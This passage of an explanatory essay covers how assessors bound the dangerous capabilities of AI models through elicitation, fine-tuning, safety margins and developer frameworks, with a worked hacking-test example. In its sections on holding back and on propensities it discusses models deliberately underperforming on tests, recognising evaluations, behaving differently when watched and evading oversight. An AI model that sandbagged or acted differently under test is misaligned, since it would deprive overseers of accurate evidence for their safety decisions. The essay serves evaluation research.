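An assessor may argue that elicitation has stopped yielding gains. To show this, the assessor needs a record of both failed and successful attempts, which UK AISI's researchers provide. The argument assumes that untried methods are no better than those already tried, which is more plausible after ten different kinds of attempt than after 162 similar persona prompts. It also assumes that nobody else will try much harder. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders may put significantly more effort into elicitation than the company puts into assessing risk, and concludes that the company's tests have to be conservative.

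Fine-tuning on similar tasks is a stronger form of elicitation than prompting, because it can bring out abilities that no prompt has reached. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist from the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends it as an extra step. If training on good examples barely raises the score, an ordinary prompt probably won't raise it much either. This inference depends on the examples being suitable and the training being competent. Bai and colleagues' small networks failed to learn multiplication from ordinary training but learned it from better-designed training. Fine-tuning is most useful to an assessor when it fails, because successful training may have taught the ability rather than revealed it.

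A developer can sometimes use a stronger model's test results to assess a weaker one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on tests of Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels, the points at which it thinks a model could pose a risk of severe harm. The company judged Flash to be less capable than Pro and therefore unlikely to reach them either. This assumes that Pro is also stronger at the dangerous skill, but a general ranking can mislead. In Dynomight's chess tests, an older model beat nearly all the newer ones. The upper bound for Flash also depends on the one for Pro, so if the testers missed an ability in Pro, they would miss it in Flash too.

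Assessors can't use a weak model's results to set an upper limit on a stronger model's abilities. Nor can they use results from a model's ordinary setting to set a limit on what the same model can do when it runs many lines of reasoning in parallel. They can still forecast a stronger model's abilities by testing a series of weaker models and extending the trend, as *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests, but the forecast will fail if the ability improves suddenly.

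Knowledge of the training data can be evidence that a model cannot do something, even without any elicitation. If a developer removed nearly every document on a specialist subject, we have reason to expect the model to fail on that subject. This assumes that the filter worked, that the user won't supply the missing documents, and that the model can't work out the missing material from what remains. The last assumption is reasonable for arbitrary facts, such as the date of an obscure battle, but much weaker for reasoning, as the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture showed.

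### How large a safety margin?

Even a correct upper bound can go out of date when people find better tools and methods. Assessors therefore want a model's score to be well below the dangerous level. METR (2025) includes both safety margins and state-of-the-art elicitation in an example framework for developers. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, so that a model should trigger a warning before it can reach a critical level between assessments. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under existing safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

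A model's score is far enough below a dangerous level if better elicitation is unlikely to close the gap. Suppose that a score of 60% would be dangerous and a model gets 35%. If better elicitation has added at most 20 points on similar tests, the model should score no higher than 55%, so the 25-point margin is just wide enough. But a gain as large as GPT-4 Turbo's would be more than twice that margin.

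METR has tried to measure typical gains so that assessors could base a margin on evidence. It warns that its tasks may have been at the level of difficulty where agents built on GPT-4 had the most to gain, which would exaggerate the effect. It also thinks a team with access to the weights could probably have improved the agents significantly more. Basing a margin on past gains means assuming that future gains will be similar, and nobody has good evidence for that yet.

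These arguments depend on different assumptions, so combining them gives stronger evidence than repeating any one of them. An assessor has much stronger grounds to conclude that a model lacks an ability if it fails after competent fine-tuning and its developers filtered the relevant text out of its training data than if it has only failed a thousand prompts.

### What developers do with the doubt

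Because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, some thresholds put the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe. Google DeepMind tracks whether a model has the ability and situational awareness to get around basic oversight. A model reaches that threshold when the company "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra used the same words. Before the release, OpenAI planned to offer the model's most advanced hacking abilities only to a group of testers at first.

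Google DeepMind makes an exception for AI research. It doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into automating such research than it does, so it may use its own experience as evidence alongside tests. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although some parts were becoming automated. Everyday use is more varied than any test, but it shows only what employees have managed to get from the model so far, which may be less than they could get.

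In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models had weak abilities to deceive on complex tasks, but acknowledged that it lacked high confidence in how well it had elicited those abilities. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for regular risk reports and for outside reviewers to examine them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming. It also finds that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, clear decision authority and truly independent audits. Without a numerical threshold, an outsider can't check whether a score plus a safety margin stays below it.

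Critics tend to attack claims about what a model can't do. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong post about that model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks), ranks OpenAI's main claims by the writer's confidence in them, with the claim that Astra meets the critical threshold for hacking at the top. The writer objects to claims about what Astra can't do, including that it can't hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

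### Models that may be holding back

So far we have assumed that a model tries to do well on the test, but models can be prompted or trained to underperform. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. *Overview*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon now addresses awareness of testing and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

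The possibility that a model is holding back weakens the claim that it can't solve a problem, but not the claim that it can, since a model that can't solve a problem has no way to fake a correct solution that someone checks. Trying more prompts may not rule out holding back as the explanation for a failure, because a model that was holding back could fail them all, while bugs and badly worded requests tend to affect only some.

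Suppose that an assessor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If the model has it, the tests would miss it 10% of the time. After the model fails, the chance that it has the ability is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

Suppose there is also a 20% chance that a model with the ability would underperform on every test. The tests would then miss the ability 28% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), and the chance that a model that fails them has the ability would be about 22%. Better prompts can reduce the 10% but not the 20%. Even if they reduced the 10% to zero, that chance would still be about 17%.

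The assessor can get below that figure only with evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as knowledge of its training data. Fine-tuning may help because it changes the model's behaviour directly, although the model might also underperform during training. A result from a stronger related model helps only if that model wasn't holding back.

### What an upper bound says about every character

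An assessor with a trusted upper bound on a network's abilities can apply it to every character the network produces, without testing each one. Suppose there is good reason to believe that a network can solve at most 40% of a set of hacking tasks without tools, within a stated number of tokens. Then even a character whose prompt describes it as a superintelligent hacker will average at most 40% under the same conditions.

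If the superintelligence nevertheless solved 60% of 200 new tasks, the assessor should conclude that either the bound was wrong or the character had help that the bound didn't allow for, such as a prompt that contained part of the solution. The result wouldn't show that the character had exceeded its network's abilities. Chance can't explain the result either, because with a true rate of 40% the standard error would be about 3.5 points, and the result is 20 points above that rate.

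The bound doesn't apply to other tasks, a larger budget or retrained weights, and it doesn't make the character harmless. If a character called a superintelligence can solve only 40% of the tasks, the name is wrong, but the character could still break into many real systems.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Suppose the default assistant solves 1.4% of the tasks on a dangerous-skill test. It may have attempted every task and failed nearly all of them, or it may have declined 98% of the tasks and solved 70% of the rest. The score is the same, but in the second case someone who gets past the refusals may find a very capable model.

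To separate the two, assessors need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers give outside testers at least a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't learned to refuse, and switch off any filters that screen its replies.

The better measure depends on the risk. If the risk is that a determined criminal will misuse a model, the relevant measure is the best performance that person could get from it. If the risk is that the model will do damage during ordinary work, we also need to know what it tends to do when nobody asks for harm. Google DeepMind's framework bases its stealth threshold on ability, but once a model reaches that threshold, the company also considers the model's propensities when deciding how much risk remains.

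In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that they have the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models it had released. It also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributes this increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Those incidents are evidence about how models tend to behave.

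A limited set of tests can miss rare behavior, so a clean record is weak evidence that a model lacks a harmful tendency, just as a string of failures is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about 90% of the time. In a million conversations, it would happen about 100 times. A clean record is even weaker evidence if the model can pick out likely tests, because it may behave well in those and differently elsewhere.

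### Five results on one test

In a hypothetical test of 200 tasks, a model has to find and exploit flaws planted in practice software. Each run allows 100,000 tokens and one attempt per task. The developer considers a score of 75% dangerous. The assessor wrote all the personas in advance. Every run except the first and third uses the expert persona.

| Run | Tasks attempted | Tasks solved | What the assessor may conclude |
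|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 20 | 12 (6%) | The network can solve at least 6%. The assistant usually declines. |
| Expert persona (security researcher) | 190 | 68 (34%) | The network can solve at least 34%. |
| Weak persona (first-year student) | 200 | 22 (11%) | The network can solve at least 11%, which the expert's score already implies. |
| Fine-tuned model | 200 | 116 (58%) | Someone who can retrain the weights can get at least 58%. The original network may or may not be able to. |
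| Original model with tools | 190 | 142 (71%) | The model and its tools together can solve at least 71%. |

Every "at least" needs a margin for sampling error. For the expert's 34%, the lower limit at 95% confidence is about 28%.

The default assistant solved 12 of the 20 tasks it attempted, but the assessor can't infer that it would have solved 60% of all 200. It may have attempted only the tasks that looked harmless, and those may have been the easiest. The student, the weak persona, outscored the assistant only because it attempted every task. The student's 22 successes would still be worth reading, because any that the expert missed would show that the network can solve more of the tasks than the expert did.

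None of the five results supports the claim that the model can't reach 75%. The best is only four points short, and nobody has run the fine-tuned model with tools. If that combination scored 85%, the assessor could say that anyone with the weights and those tools can pass the dangerous level. Users who can only send prompts might still be unable to.

Suppose instead that all five runs had scored below 5%, that the fine-tuning had used plenty of good examples, and that a stronger model from the same family had also failed. The assessor could reasonably write that the model probably can't reach 75% with these tools and this budget. The margin would be 70 points, slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo's gain. The assessor would still be assuming that neither model was holding back.
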